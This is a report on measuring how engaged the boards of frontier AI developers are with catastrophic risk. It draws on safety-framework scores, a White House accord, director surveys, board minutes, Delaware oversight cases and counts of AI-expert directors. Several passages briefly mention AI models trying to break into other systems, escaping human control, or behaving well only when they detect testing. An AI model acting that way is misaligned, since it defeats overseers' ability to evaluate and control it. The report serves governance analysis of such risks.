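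SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public only in June 2026, so it has had little time to file proxy statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power with Elon Musk. As at Meta, even a committee with a strong charter might struggle to delay a model that the controlling shareholder wanted to release.

### SaferAI's scores for board oversight

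Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve safety frameworks for two kinds of high-level oversight. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on oversight of risk by the board, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on oversight by a body outside the board, and ten of the other eleven companies scored 0%.

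Anthropic's ranking depends heavily on what the index includes. Anthropic would rank far behind Naver if the index included only board oversight, but ahead of at least ten companies if it included only outside bodies, because of the trust. Neither ranking shows which arrangement would be more likely to stop a dangerous release.

Naver's scores show why a committee should not be judged in isolation. On paper, Naver's board has a clear duty to oversee risk, but the company scored low on risk owners and reporting because its framework contains little about who manages each risk or what information the directors would receive.

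OpenAI's 90% has a different weakness. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated its main safety framework since April 2025, months before the restructuring. A score based on the framework alone would therefore miss the committee's move to the Foundation and its strongest documented power, which is the power to halt releases, secured by the attorneys general. Anthropic's 25% is also out of date, because its policy changed in February 2026 and the board must now approve some Risk Reports.

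Companies could raise low governance scores fairly easily. A company that matched its peers' best commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues found no larger gap in any other area of the frameworks. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. A company can quickly add a committee to its framework, so a rise in these scores would be weak evidence that boards had become more engaged.

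### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI's agreement with California has more legal force. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

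The Accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, calls for each company to set up four layers of controls. In the first, the company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. The fourth is an "independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

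This would be a big change to some signatories' written frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% for the involvement of internal auditors, so they did not guarantee that the board would hear from anyone inside the company whose job was to check the safety teams' work. A committee that hears from both internal and external reviewers can compare their accounts and ask about any differences.

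The Accord calls for roughly a level 3 committee, with independent members who regularly receive information. The duty to make sure problems get fixed implies some authority over management, but the clause does not mention delaying or halting a release. It also does not define "independent", set a number of meetings, give the committee a budget or require it to publish anything. The outside checks are loosely specified too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither establishes a common auditor nor requires a single testing method, so two committees could receive reports that are not comparable.

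It is also unclear which board should provide the committee. OpenAI could name the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation and can halt releases, or the company's Audit & Risk Committee, which has only independent directors. Either would plausibly satisfy the Accord, but they would provide very different oversight. Google's and xAI's committees would presumably have to come from the boards of Alphabet and SpaceX.

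Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covers a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the six signatories and the administration's AI task force. The White House said afterwards that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The article does not identify a committee at any of the six companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees that might qualify, but that does not show that either company has given its committee the new role.

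Those dates would allow a company without a suitable committee to hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets. The executives would then have chosen the person who reports on their work, although the committee could later ask for a replacement. The committee's task at its first meeting is also narrower than the role the Accord gives it. It is to review the company's compliance with the Accord, which it could do by confirming that the team, the auditor and the controls exist, without discussing whether any model is dangerous.

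### When every company has a committee

If all six companies keep to the Accord, having a committee will no longer distinguish them. Suppose the boards of five out of ten developers are engaged with catastrophic risk. Before any agreement, four of the engaged boards and one of the others have a risk committee. An outsider can then put the chance that a board is engaged at 80% if it has a committee and 20% if it doesn't.

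Now suppose all ten companies create a committee and nothing else changes. Five of the ten boards are engaged, so a board with a committee has a 50% chance of being engaged, the same as a board picked at random. Having a committee then no longer helps identify engaged boards, even if every company acts in good faith.

The new committees might still lead directors to ask better questions. If engagement rose at all ten companies as a result, comparing the companies with one another would not reveal it, so an analyst would have to compare each board with its own record before the change. The date of adoption could also remain useful evidence, because a company that created a committee before the government asked for one had some other reason to do so, even if that reason was partly its reputation.

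Comparisons between companies would then have to rely on features that still differ, such as a right of approval, access to test results, paid advisers and members' ties to management. A missing committee would also be more informative than it is today. If five signatories' committees had met by 31 January 2027 and the sixth company had not named one, investors would have good reason to ask why.

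## How often boards discuss the risk

A committee that can halt a release is of little use if it seldom meets, so outsiders often ask how frequently directors discuss a risk. They can compare that frequency across companies and years, but they can't tell from it how the directors used the time.

### Asking directors, counting agenda items and reading minutes

The cheapest method is to ask directors, but this relies entirely on their memory. Directors also know what a responsible board is supposed to do, so they may overstate how often theirs discusses the risk. Vague wording makes this easier. Corporate Board Member's *New Research* reports that about half of the directors polled had given risk more time on the full board's agenda, but an increase from five minutes to ten would also fit that description.

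A researcher can instead count agenda items. The corporate secretary prepares and keeps the board's agendas, which often include the time planned for each item. Agendas don't depend on memory, but they show only what the company planned. An item with a 30-minute slot may get five minutes if the budget discussion overruns. A company can also inflate the count by splitting one briefing into three items or by adding a standing "AI safety update" that nobody prepares for. The count can be too low as well, since a director may raise the danger of a model while the board is discussing something else.

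Reading the minutes takes the most work but is the most informative method, because a reader can count questions, requests for information and changed decisions as well as topics. The company holds the minutes, and its lawyers often check the wording. A sentence such as "a robust discussion followed" is easy to add and can make the board seem more engaged than it was. Brief minutes can make a searching discussion look like a formality.

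### What the general surveys asked

Protiviti, a consulting firm, and BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors, surveyed 772 board members and senior executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) reports that 26% said AI was a regular agenda topic at every board meeting, which is the figure commentators quote most often. Protiviti describes this as one in four directors, but 36% of the sample were executives who did not sit on a board.

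Protiviti asked, "To what extent is the board integrating AI into its oversight agenda?" Besides the 26%, 32% said the board mainly kept AI for discussions of strategy, 19% said it came up only when management raised it, 9% said the board discussed it twice a year, and 13% said rarely. These answers overlap, because a board that discusses AI at two strategy meetings a year could choose either the strategy answer or the twice-a-year answer. Protiviti also says that AI is an ad hoc topic in more than 40% of organisations, which is true only if discussing it twice a year counts as ad hoc.

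Protiviti acknowledges in *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) that some respondents may have left out committee meetings. That could matter a great deal for a developer whose safety committee handles most of the board's safety work. Directors in the survey who sat on several boards answered for the largest company.

In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, gave respondents a checklist and asked, "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" Of 146 respondents, 62% ticked "Set aside agenda time for full-board discussion of AI". This doesn't show how often boards discussed AI, because a board that had discussed it once could tick the same box as one that discussed it every month. Only 49% said their board had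 assessed the risks of AI, so at least 13% had made time for AI without assessing its risks. Few boards had decided in advance what executives must tell them, as 6% had set metrics for management's reports.

NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) compares the 62% that set aside agenda time for AI in 2025 with the 23% that said in 2023 that AI featured regularly in board conversations. Some of the increase, possibly a lot of it, comes from the change of question, because setting aside agenda time is a much lower bar than discussing AI regularly. The newer edition for public companies (NACD, 2026), based on 192 respondents, covers strategy, risk and human capital but has no separate section on AI, so it doesn't update the 62%.

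In Deloitte's *Board oversight of AI trends* (2025), none of the large companies had AI on the agenda of every regular board meeting, and 70% of them discussed it as the need arose. By contrast, four in ten respondents from large organisations in Protiviti's survey said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. Deloitte's survey covers 80 listed companies, 56 of which answered the question on frequency, and most of its answers came from corporate secretaries and company lawyers.

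| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protiviti, late 2025 | 772 directors and executives worldwide | How far the board includes AI in its agenda | 26% at every meeting |
| NACD, 2025 | 146 directors and others who serve public company boards | Whether the board has set aside time for AI | 62% yes |
| Deloitte, April 2025 | 56 companies, mostly through secretaries and lawyers | How often AI is on board or committee agendas | Every regular board meeting: 0% of large companies, 13% of mid-sized ones |

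Directors may exaggerate more than secretaries, but the surveys also differed in other ways. Deloitte's came months earlier, had a much smaller sample, and offered "quarterly" as a separate answer, which for a board that meets four times a year is the same as every meeting. Who is asked and how the question is worded could therefore affect the results more than any real difference between boards. To separate the effect of the respondent from that of the wording, a researcher would have to ask a director and the secretary of the same company the same question.

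### Frontier developers and the meaning of "AI"

None of these surveys can show how often a frontier developer's board discusses catastrophic risk. The published results don't name companies, so readers can't identify any response from a frontier developer's director. Protiviti's closest category is technology, media and telecommunications, which made up 14% of the sample, or about 108 people, and could include phone companies and publishers. In that group, 55% reported discussing AI at every meeting. In NACD's 2026 survey, only 9% of the respondents who gave a sector, about 14 people, came from information technology and communication services.

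The surveys were also about the more ordinary risks of using AI. Protiviti asked about companies adopting AI in their own operations. Its respondents' biggest obstacle was "managing risks associated with AI innovation", but no question mentions biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026), a Deloitte executive says the AI risks that worried boards were data security, regulatory compliance, retraining workers and staff using unapproved tools.

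People who quote the figures sometimes overlook this distinction. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, an essay by four governance specialists, opens with an AI model that can hack large companies by itself, then cites Protiviti's 26% as confirmation of the danger. A reader could easily conclude that 26% of boards regularly discuss such models, when many of those boards may have been discussing customer service software.

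Even a survey limited to frontier developers would need to define what counts as discussing AI. AI is these companies' product, so almost every item on a board's agenda concerns it. A director could truthfully answer that the board discusses AI at every meeting, even if it spent the whole year on prices, chips and data centres.

### Frequent discussion and financial returns

Protiviti reports that AI was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of organisations with high returns from AI, compared with 13% of those with low returns. According to its press release, boards with AI as a standing item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns".

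Protiviti asked the same people how they perceived their company's returns and how often its board discussed AI, so someone enthusiastic about AI might give high answers to both questions. Good returns could also lead to more discussion, since a board has more reason to discuss a project that is making money. Or a third factor could explain both, such as how much of the company's business depends on AI.

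Even if frequent discussion of AI did raise returns, that would not be evidence that it improves safety. A developer whose board discusses AI at every meeting can still release a model early, which may increase both its returns and the chance of a catastrophe.

Protiviti's results on priorities point to the same problem. It asked respondents to rank the topics boards should cover over the next year. In the high-return group, 32% put integrating AI into strategy first and 8% put the governance framework first. In the low-return group, the figures were 22% and 15%. Protiviti's explanation is that companies with more experience of AI already have a framework. That may well be right, but it also means the boards that talk about AI most often may be talking mainly about strategy.

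### The UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey

Britain's annual survey of how organisations manage cyber security is a better model for repeated measurement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission it. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos drew random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities and questioned most of them by telephone. Because the samples were random, the results don't depend on which directors were interested enough to volunteer.

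Two of the questions concern boards. One asks medium and large organisations how often "directors, trustees or other senior managers" receive an update on cyber security. The answers are specific:

| Frequency of updates | Medium businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least monthly | 41% | 52% |
| Quarterly | 16% | 29% |
| Annually | 13% | 2% |
| Less than once a year | 3% | 1% |
| Each time there is a breach or attack | 16% | 12% |
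| Never | 5% | 0% |
| Don't know | 7% | 4% |

The fifth answer is useful to copy because it separates organisations whose directors hear about the risk on a schedule from those whose directors hear about it only after something has gone wrong.

The other question is whether a board member is explicitly responsible for cyber security. This was true of 31% of all businesses, up from 27% a year earlier, and of 68% of large businesses. These figures are the closest official equivalent to a count of boards with a named director for catastrophic AI risk.

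In 2025 DSIT added a question about what the updates contain. Among businesses that provide updates, 79% covered how the business manages the risk, but only 61% covered the number of significant attacks detected. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers whether directors are told about test results, near misses and disagreements among staff.

DSIT also explains how far readers can trust year-to-year changes. The share of large businesses giving updates at least annually fell from 91% to 83%, but DSIT treats the figures as consistent because only 155 large businesses took part and chance could explain the difference. For medium businesses, a fall from 78% to 70% was statistically significant. DSIT lists changes to the questions and, in its technical report, advises against comparing the series with a government survey from before 2016, which relied on volunteers and used different wording.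 A similar warning would have improved NACD's comparison of 2023 with 2025.

The UK survey still has weaknesses as a measure of boards. A large business that gave its executives monthly updates but its directors none would appear in the top row of the table. The person who answers is usually responsible for cyber security, and so has a reason to report that senior people are well informed, although the answers are confidential. Receiving updates also doesn't mean that leaders discuss the risk. In a follow-up interview, someone at a small business said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

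The method would also need changes for frontier developers. There are so few that a government could question all of them instead of a sample. This would eliminate sampling error, but a company that refused to answer would leave a large gap in the data.

### What researchers found in board minutes

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) looked at more than frequency, using the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held shares, including nine it owned outright. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. They ran to 4,758 pages and recorded what each person said, making them far more detailed than the minutes many companies keep.

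The researchers divided the meetings into 2,459 items, of which 1,422 ended in a decision and 1,037 were updates. For each item they recorded the topic and then coded several features by hand:

- whether the board's decision was fully, partly or not in line with the chief executive's proposal
- whether directors asked for more information or a further update
- whether the board took an initiative, which could be minor (changing some terms of a lease) or major (working out a new policy)
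- whether management offered at least two options
- whether any director voted against the others or abstained

Directors asked for more information on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. According to the paper's text, they disagreed wholly or partly with the chief executive in 2.5% of cases. The abstract gives 3.3%, but in the text that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous. Management offered a choice of options on about 1% of items.

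These boards look passive when interventions are counted by agenda item, but much more active when they are counted by meeting. In 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. The average meeting had about six items, so a board that rarely intervened on any one of them would still usually intervene at least once per meeting. An analyst comparing two developers would have to use the same unit for both and know whether the interventions concerned dangerous models or routine matters such as an office lease.

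The minutes also showed that in at least two cases the board had forced out the chief executive, which nobody could have known from published information. The paper favors minutes over interviews because directors may have an inflated view of their own contribution.

Minutes leave out conversations outside the boardroom, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge, so they would not show that a director had called the chief executive the night before and got a proposal withdrawn. The sample is also limited to state-controlled companies in one country nearly twenty years ago. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that these companies' boards resemble those of listed companies in size and membership, and that interview studies of American boards describe similar behaviour. The coding scheme is therefore reasonable to borrow, but the percentages are a poor benchmark for a board deciding whether to release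 a frontier model.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware judges have looked for similar signs when shareholders have sued directors for failing to oversee a serious risk. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement, and most of these claims fail.

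*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records, then sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no schedule for the board to consider it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received contamination warnings, but the shareholder found no sign in the minutes that these had reached the board or that directors had regularly discussed food safety.

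Blue Bell argued that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court didn't accept this as evidence that directors were monitoring food safety, which was critical to a company that makes only ice cream. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that cited regular "AI updates" as proof that its board oversees catastrophic risk.

The Boeing case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main oversight claim proceed. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee concentrated on other risks. Safety was not a regular agenda item. Managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to directors, and tended to send them information about production and the business. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

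Neither ruling decided whether the directors had broken the law. At that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' factual claims are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour, and both cases settled before trial. Food and aircraft safety were also heavily regulated, and Delaware courts apply the duty more readily to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. Laws such as California's SB 53 give shareholders of AI developers a stronger basis for such claims, but it is still uncertain how a court would treat a danger that no statute covers.

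The rulings are better for identifying neglect than engagement. If a risk is critical to the business and the board has no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no mention of it in the minutes, it's hard to argue that directors were monitoring it. Having all three is much weaker evidence of engagement, since lawyers who have read *Marchand* could advise a board to put safety on every agenda and mention it in every set of minutes.

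### Access to minutes since 2025

Auditors and supervisors may be able to read board minutes inside a company. For most outsiders, the main way to see them is through a shareholder's legal right to inspect records, which Blue Bell's shareholder used. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. In the Boeing case, shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages before filing their complaint.

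Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The amended law lists the records shareholders can normally inspect, including board and committee minutes and materials directors received in connection with board actions, but not emails between directors and executives. To get records outside the list, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The court has more freedom if the company has not kept minutes. Shareholders must also describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and the company can require them to keep the records confidential.

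The change makes formal minutes more important and gives companies more control over the evidence. If the minutes record only that the board discussed safety, a shareholder will find it harder to use emails to learn what directors asked. The wording about actions taken may also exclude some briefings. If directors saw slides about a dangerous capability and made no decision, a company could argue that the slides are not on the list, even though an investigator would want to know that the board heard bad news and did nothing.

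Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, anyone can buy shares and ask to inspect its records, provided they have a proper purpose. OpenAI's shareholders could ask for the company's board minutes, but not for those of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, because the Foundation has no shareholders. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules don't cover its board.

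### Two boards with four discussions a year

Alder and Birch are fictional frontier developers. Each board meets quarterly and spends 20 minutes per meeting on whether the company's models could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. An agenda count would show four discussions and 80 minutes a year for each board. Both could tell Protiviti that they discuss AI at every meeting and tick NACD's box.

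In the second quarter, each board sees a slide showing that a new model completed 12% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, well below the company's 25% threshold. Alder's directors thank the head of safety and approve the release. Alder's board resembles what the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay calls a "clueless board", which receives a "sanitized" two-page update once a quarter.

At Birch, a director asks how many attempts the model had at each task and learns that it had only one. A real attacker could try many times, so the board postpones the decision and asks for results with ten attempts. In the third quarter, the testers report that the model completed 31% of the tasks within ten attempts. Executives still propose a full release, with extra monitoring. The board instead limits access to vetted security firms, and in the fourth quarter it checks whether anyone has got around the restriction.

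Survey questions can tell the boards apart if they ask for particulars:

| Question about the past 12 months | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At how many meetings did the full board discuss whether your models could enable mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or escape human control? Leave out your company's own use of AI tools. Answer separately for committees. | 4 | 4 |
| 2. At the second-quarter meeting, how many minutes went to presentations on this subject and how many to directors' questions? | 18 and 2 | 8 and 12 |
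| 3. What evidence did directors ask for that management had not supplied, and when did they receive it? | None | Results with ten attempts, the next quarter |
| 4. Which proposal did the board delay, reject or change, and what had management proposed? | None | A full release became a limited one |
| 5. Which proposal did the board accept unchanged, and what evidence persuaded it? | The release, because the result was below the threshold | A new filter, after an outside team failed to get past it |
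| 6. Which earlier decision did the board go back to, and what did it find? | None | The access limits, which had held |

The first question doesn't distinguish between the two boards, but it would identify a board that had no discussions. On the fifth, directors get credit for examining a sound proposal even if they don't change it. Answers to questions 3 to 6 are harder to inflate than a frequency because each should match a dated document. A researcher could ask a director and the corporate secretary these questions separately and compare their answers.

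A single year without a request for more information would be weak evidence that Alder's board is disengaged. If directors asked for more information on 8% of items, as at the Israeli companies, and did so independently for each item, a board with four items a year would make no request in about 72% of years (0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72). Five years without a request would be stronger evidence, because the probability of that is only about 19%. Since five years is a long time to wait, a survey should also cover committee meetings, which would provide more items to count.

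It would be difficult to keep companies' answers confidential. The UK can promise anonymity because its sample contains thousands of organisations, but a description of one delayed release could identify a frontier developer. A regulator could collect the answers in private and publish only totals. Companies might then answer more frankly, but investors would not learn how Alder's board had answered.

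## Directors' expertise and the technical knowledge gap

The knowledge gap is the difference between what directors understand about AI systems and what the company's technical staff understand. In a fictional example, a director at Birch asked how many attempts a model had at each hacking task because she knew that a single attempt proves little. Directors at Alder met just as often and saw the same slide, but they didn't know that anything was missing. Frontier developers don't publish measurements of the gap, so most of the available figures describe large companies in general.

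### Biographies, skills tables, self-ratings and tests

Listed American companies print a short biography of each director in their proxy statements. A researcher can code these biographies by using a written rule to record whether each director counts as an expert. This takes little effort and covers thousands of directors, but the results depend on what the company chose to write.

Many proxy statements also have a skills table, with a tick for each skill a director has. The company chooses the skills and decides who gets a tick. A tick for "technology" could go to a director who designed chips or to one whose only experience is approving a software budget. Some of the large investors interviewed for EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* said that "technology" may no longer be specific enough.

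Researchers can use surveys to ask directors to rate their own understanding, or to ask executives to rate the board's. This can reveal knowledge that no biography mentions, such as a banker's year of private study. But people differ on what counts as good understanding.

A test could ask directors questions that have right answers, such as "A model failed a hacking task in all ten attempts. If it really succeeds one time in five, how likely was that result?" The answer is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so ten failures don't rule out a model that succeeds fairly often. Another kind of test gives directors a briefing that leaves out something important and records who asks for it. Tests come closest to measuring the knowledge that matters in a boardroom, but directors have good reason to refuse them, since a low score could be brought up in a lawsuit. A company could also coach its directors on the questions.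 None of the surveys in this section included a test.

### How researchers code a biography

*Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, gives an unusually full account of its rule for classifying directors. All three work for MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes and rates companies' governance. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to classify people who served as directors of 1,120 large and mid-sized companies between December 2021 and June 2025, based on their biographies. They ran three copies of the model on each person and used the majority result.

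A director counts as an expert if they have worked on AI, led an organisation closely related to it, regulated it, or directed investments in it, or if they hold an advanced degree in it. A bachelor's degree or a seat on another company's board isn't enough. Board seats are excluded so that one appointment can't serve as the qualification for the next.

The model identified 286 experts among 14,528 people, or 2%. The share of companies with at least one expert rose from about 15% to 25% over the period. Tufford and colleagues applied each person's latest biography to every year, so the rise could not come from companies adding AI to the biographies of existing directors. The 2% may be too low, because the researchers found no biography for 21% of the people and counted them as non-experts.

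MSCI analysts checked 254 biographies by hand and estimated that GPT-5 was 97% accurate. If only about 2% of directors are experts, answering "no" every time would be about 98% accurate, so the 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. An error rate of 3% across the whole sample would mean about 436 mistakes, more than the number of experts the model found. It would be more useful to know how many of the model's "yes" answers the analysts agreed with and how many experts it missed.

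Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* describes a measure based on keywords instead. In 2019, the Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched directors' biographies for 275 words and phrases that it associated with understanding digital technology. A board counted as "digitally savvy" if at least three directors qualified, and 24% of boards did. When CISR repeated the search in 2024 with the same words, 72% did. CISR then drew up a new list that gave more weight to AI and other recent technologies, and 26% of boards qualified as "digitally and AI savvy".

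The result for 2024 is therefore 72% or 26%, depending on the keyword list. CISR sees the jump to 72% as a sign that boards had turned towards digital issues. That probably explains part of the increase, but a keyword search can't distinguish between directors gaining knowledge and companies changing their wording. The new list also covers subjects such as privacy technology, so a board can count as "AI savvy" without having three directors who know much about AI.

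CISR requires three expert directors because companies with one or two did no better financially than companies with none. One board chair told the researchers that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other". CISR measured financial performance, so its findings don't show how many experts a board needs to oversee a dangerous model.

### What company disclosures show

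The most cited figures on directors' AI expertise come from *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), by The Conference Board, a business research organisation. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies. The share of their directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%, and the share with disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%.

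The Conference Board mostly describes these figures as shares of directors, but at one point it says that 51% "of companies" disclose technology skills. The AI figure is more plausibly a share of directors. If 2.7% were the share of companies, only 13 or 14 companies in the index would have a director with AI expertise, whereas Tufford and colleagues found AI experts on at least a quarter of the 465 American boards they studied. An earlier Conference Board release, reproduced in SustainabilityHQ's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%*, put the technology figure at 44% for 2025 rather than 51%.

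Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, reviewed disclosures by companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. In 2025, 44% of them mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. Most of the companies that added AI experience to biographies did so for directors who were already on the board. Some of those directors may have learned a lot in a year, but much of the rise could come from companies rewriting the biographies to mention experience the directors already had.

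EY's standard was also loose. The experience EY found ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) reports that this experience also included sitting on an AI company's board, which MSCI's rule excludes.

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, has the highest count. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS data from June 2026, in which about a fifth of non-executive directors at S&P 500 companies have AI skills. That is more than seven times the Conference Board's share. Six months of recruitment can't explain the difference, since 62% of these directors had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. ISS must be counting people whom the Conference Board leaves out.

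Some widely quoted figures combine directors' expertise with other forms of AI oversight. *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that over 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in the year to September 2023. A company counted if it disclosed an expert director, a committee responsible for AI or an AI ethics board. The figure is therefore only an upper limit on the share that disclosed an expert director.

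### From 2.7% of directors to 26% of boards

The share of boards with at least one AI expert can be much larger than the share of directors who are AI experts. Tonello reports in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that most boards have eight to 12 directors. Suppose that every board has 11 directors and that 2.7% of all directors have AI expertise, distributed randomly across boards. The probability that none of a board's 11 directors is an expert would be 0.973¹¹, or about 0.74, so about 26% of boards would have at least one.

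The result depends on how experts are distributed across boards. If no board had more than one, the same number of experts would put one on about 30% of boards (11 × 2.7%). If they always sat in groups of three, only about 10% of boards would have any. Board size matters less. If experts were spread randomly, 20% of eight-seat boards and 28% of 12-seat boards would have at least one.

| Source | Who counts as having AI expertise | Share of directors | Share of boards |
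|---|---|---:|---:|
| The Conference Board, 2025 | Those whose expertise the company discloses | 2.7% | About 26%, if spread at random |
| Tufford and colleagues, mid-2025 | Those with professional or advanced academic experience | 2% | 25% |
| Woerner, 2024 | Those whose biographies contain CISR's new keywords | Not given | 26%, with three or more |
| Niemann, 2025 | Anyone whose listed qualifications mention AI | Not given | 44% |
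| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | Non-executives with AI skills, according to ISS | About 20% | 68% |

The three figures near 25% measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. The Conference Board's figure is a calculation, MSCI counts boards with one expert, and CISR requires three directors who meet an easier test.

Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites another figure, that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. If this figure used the Conference Board's definition, about 150 experts would sit on about 65 boards, an average of more than two per board. The two counts more likely used different definitions or dates.

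A critic can make boards look unprepared by quoting the share of directors who have technical expertise, while a company can defend its record by quoting the share of boards with at least one such director. An analyst should ask for both figures and for the criteria used to decide which directors count as experts.

### Where the "two thirds of directors" figure comes from

Articles about boards often say that two thirds of directors know little or nothing about AI. The figure appears to come from *Governance of AI*, for which Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025. Executives made up 16% of the sample, and 66% of all respondents said that their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI.

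Several publications then repeated the figure with different attributions. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* attributes it to "a global survey of directors" and cites it alongside Deloitte's finding that nearly a third of boards had no AI on their agendas. Axios calls it McKinsey's survey. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay credits EY with the finding that two thirds of directors say their boards "don't know enough about AI", but Deloitte summarises its own result in exactly the same words.

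The meaning of the figure also changed. Sivesind (2025) writes in *The AI Reckoning* that 66% of directors report having little or no knowledge of AI themselves, but Deloitte asked about the board as a whole, although its report later describes the finding as one about respondents' own knowledge. Answers to the two questions can differ a lot. On a board with two AI researchers and eight novices, all ten directors might say that the board knows enough because it can rely on the researchers, or that it doesn't because most of them are novices.

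In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 23% called their boards highly fluent in AI. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay instead presents this figure as the share of directors who describe themselves as fluent.

Deloitte reports an improvement from Deloitte (2024), which found 79% with limited or no knowledge. The 13-point drop is too large to be explained by chance in random samples of this size, but Deloitte doesn't describe its samples as random or say that it surveyed the same people twice, so the change may partly reflect who responded. Respondents' standards may also have shifted, since a director who started using a chatbot in 2024 may feel better informed in 2025 without knowing any more about how the company could be harmed. In Fortune (2024), Omar Khawaja of the software company Databricks warns boards against confusing heavy use of AI with an understanding of how it works.

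### Business experience and knowledge of dangerous models

Even an accurate count of AI experts on boards would be little help in assessing engagement with catastrophic risk if it counted the wrong knowledge. MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024) usefully separates three types of expertise: "direct" expertise in developing and applying AI, "transferable" expertise in a related field such as data science, and "ancillary" expertise in AI's possible risks and consequences. Only 2.4% of about 24,000 directors had direct expertise. But MSCI's examples of ancillary expertise are data privacy and intellectual property law, neither of which would help a director judge whether a model could assist in making a pathogen.

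A director overseeing catastrophic risk needs to understand how evaluations work, including how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities and what a failed attempt can rule out. Directors also need to understand misuse, such as which step of a cyberattack or a weapons project is hardest for the attacker and whether the model makes it easier. A third subject is loss of control, which includes how a model could pursue a goal that nobody intended, or behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

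Public biographies give a rough idea of who has this knowledge at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Director | Background | Most relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | Alignment researcher who led AI safety at a US government institute | Evaluations and loss of control |
| Zico Kolter, OpenAI Foundation | Computer scientist who studies how attackers get past models' safeguards | Evaluations and misuse |
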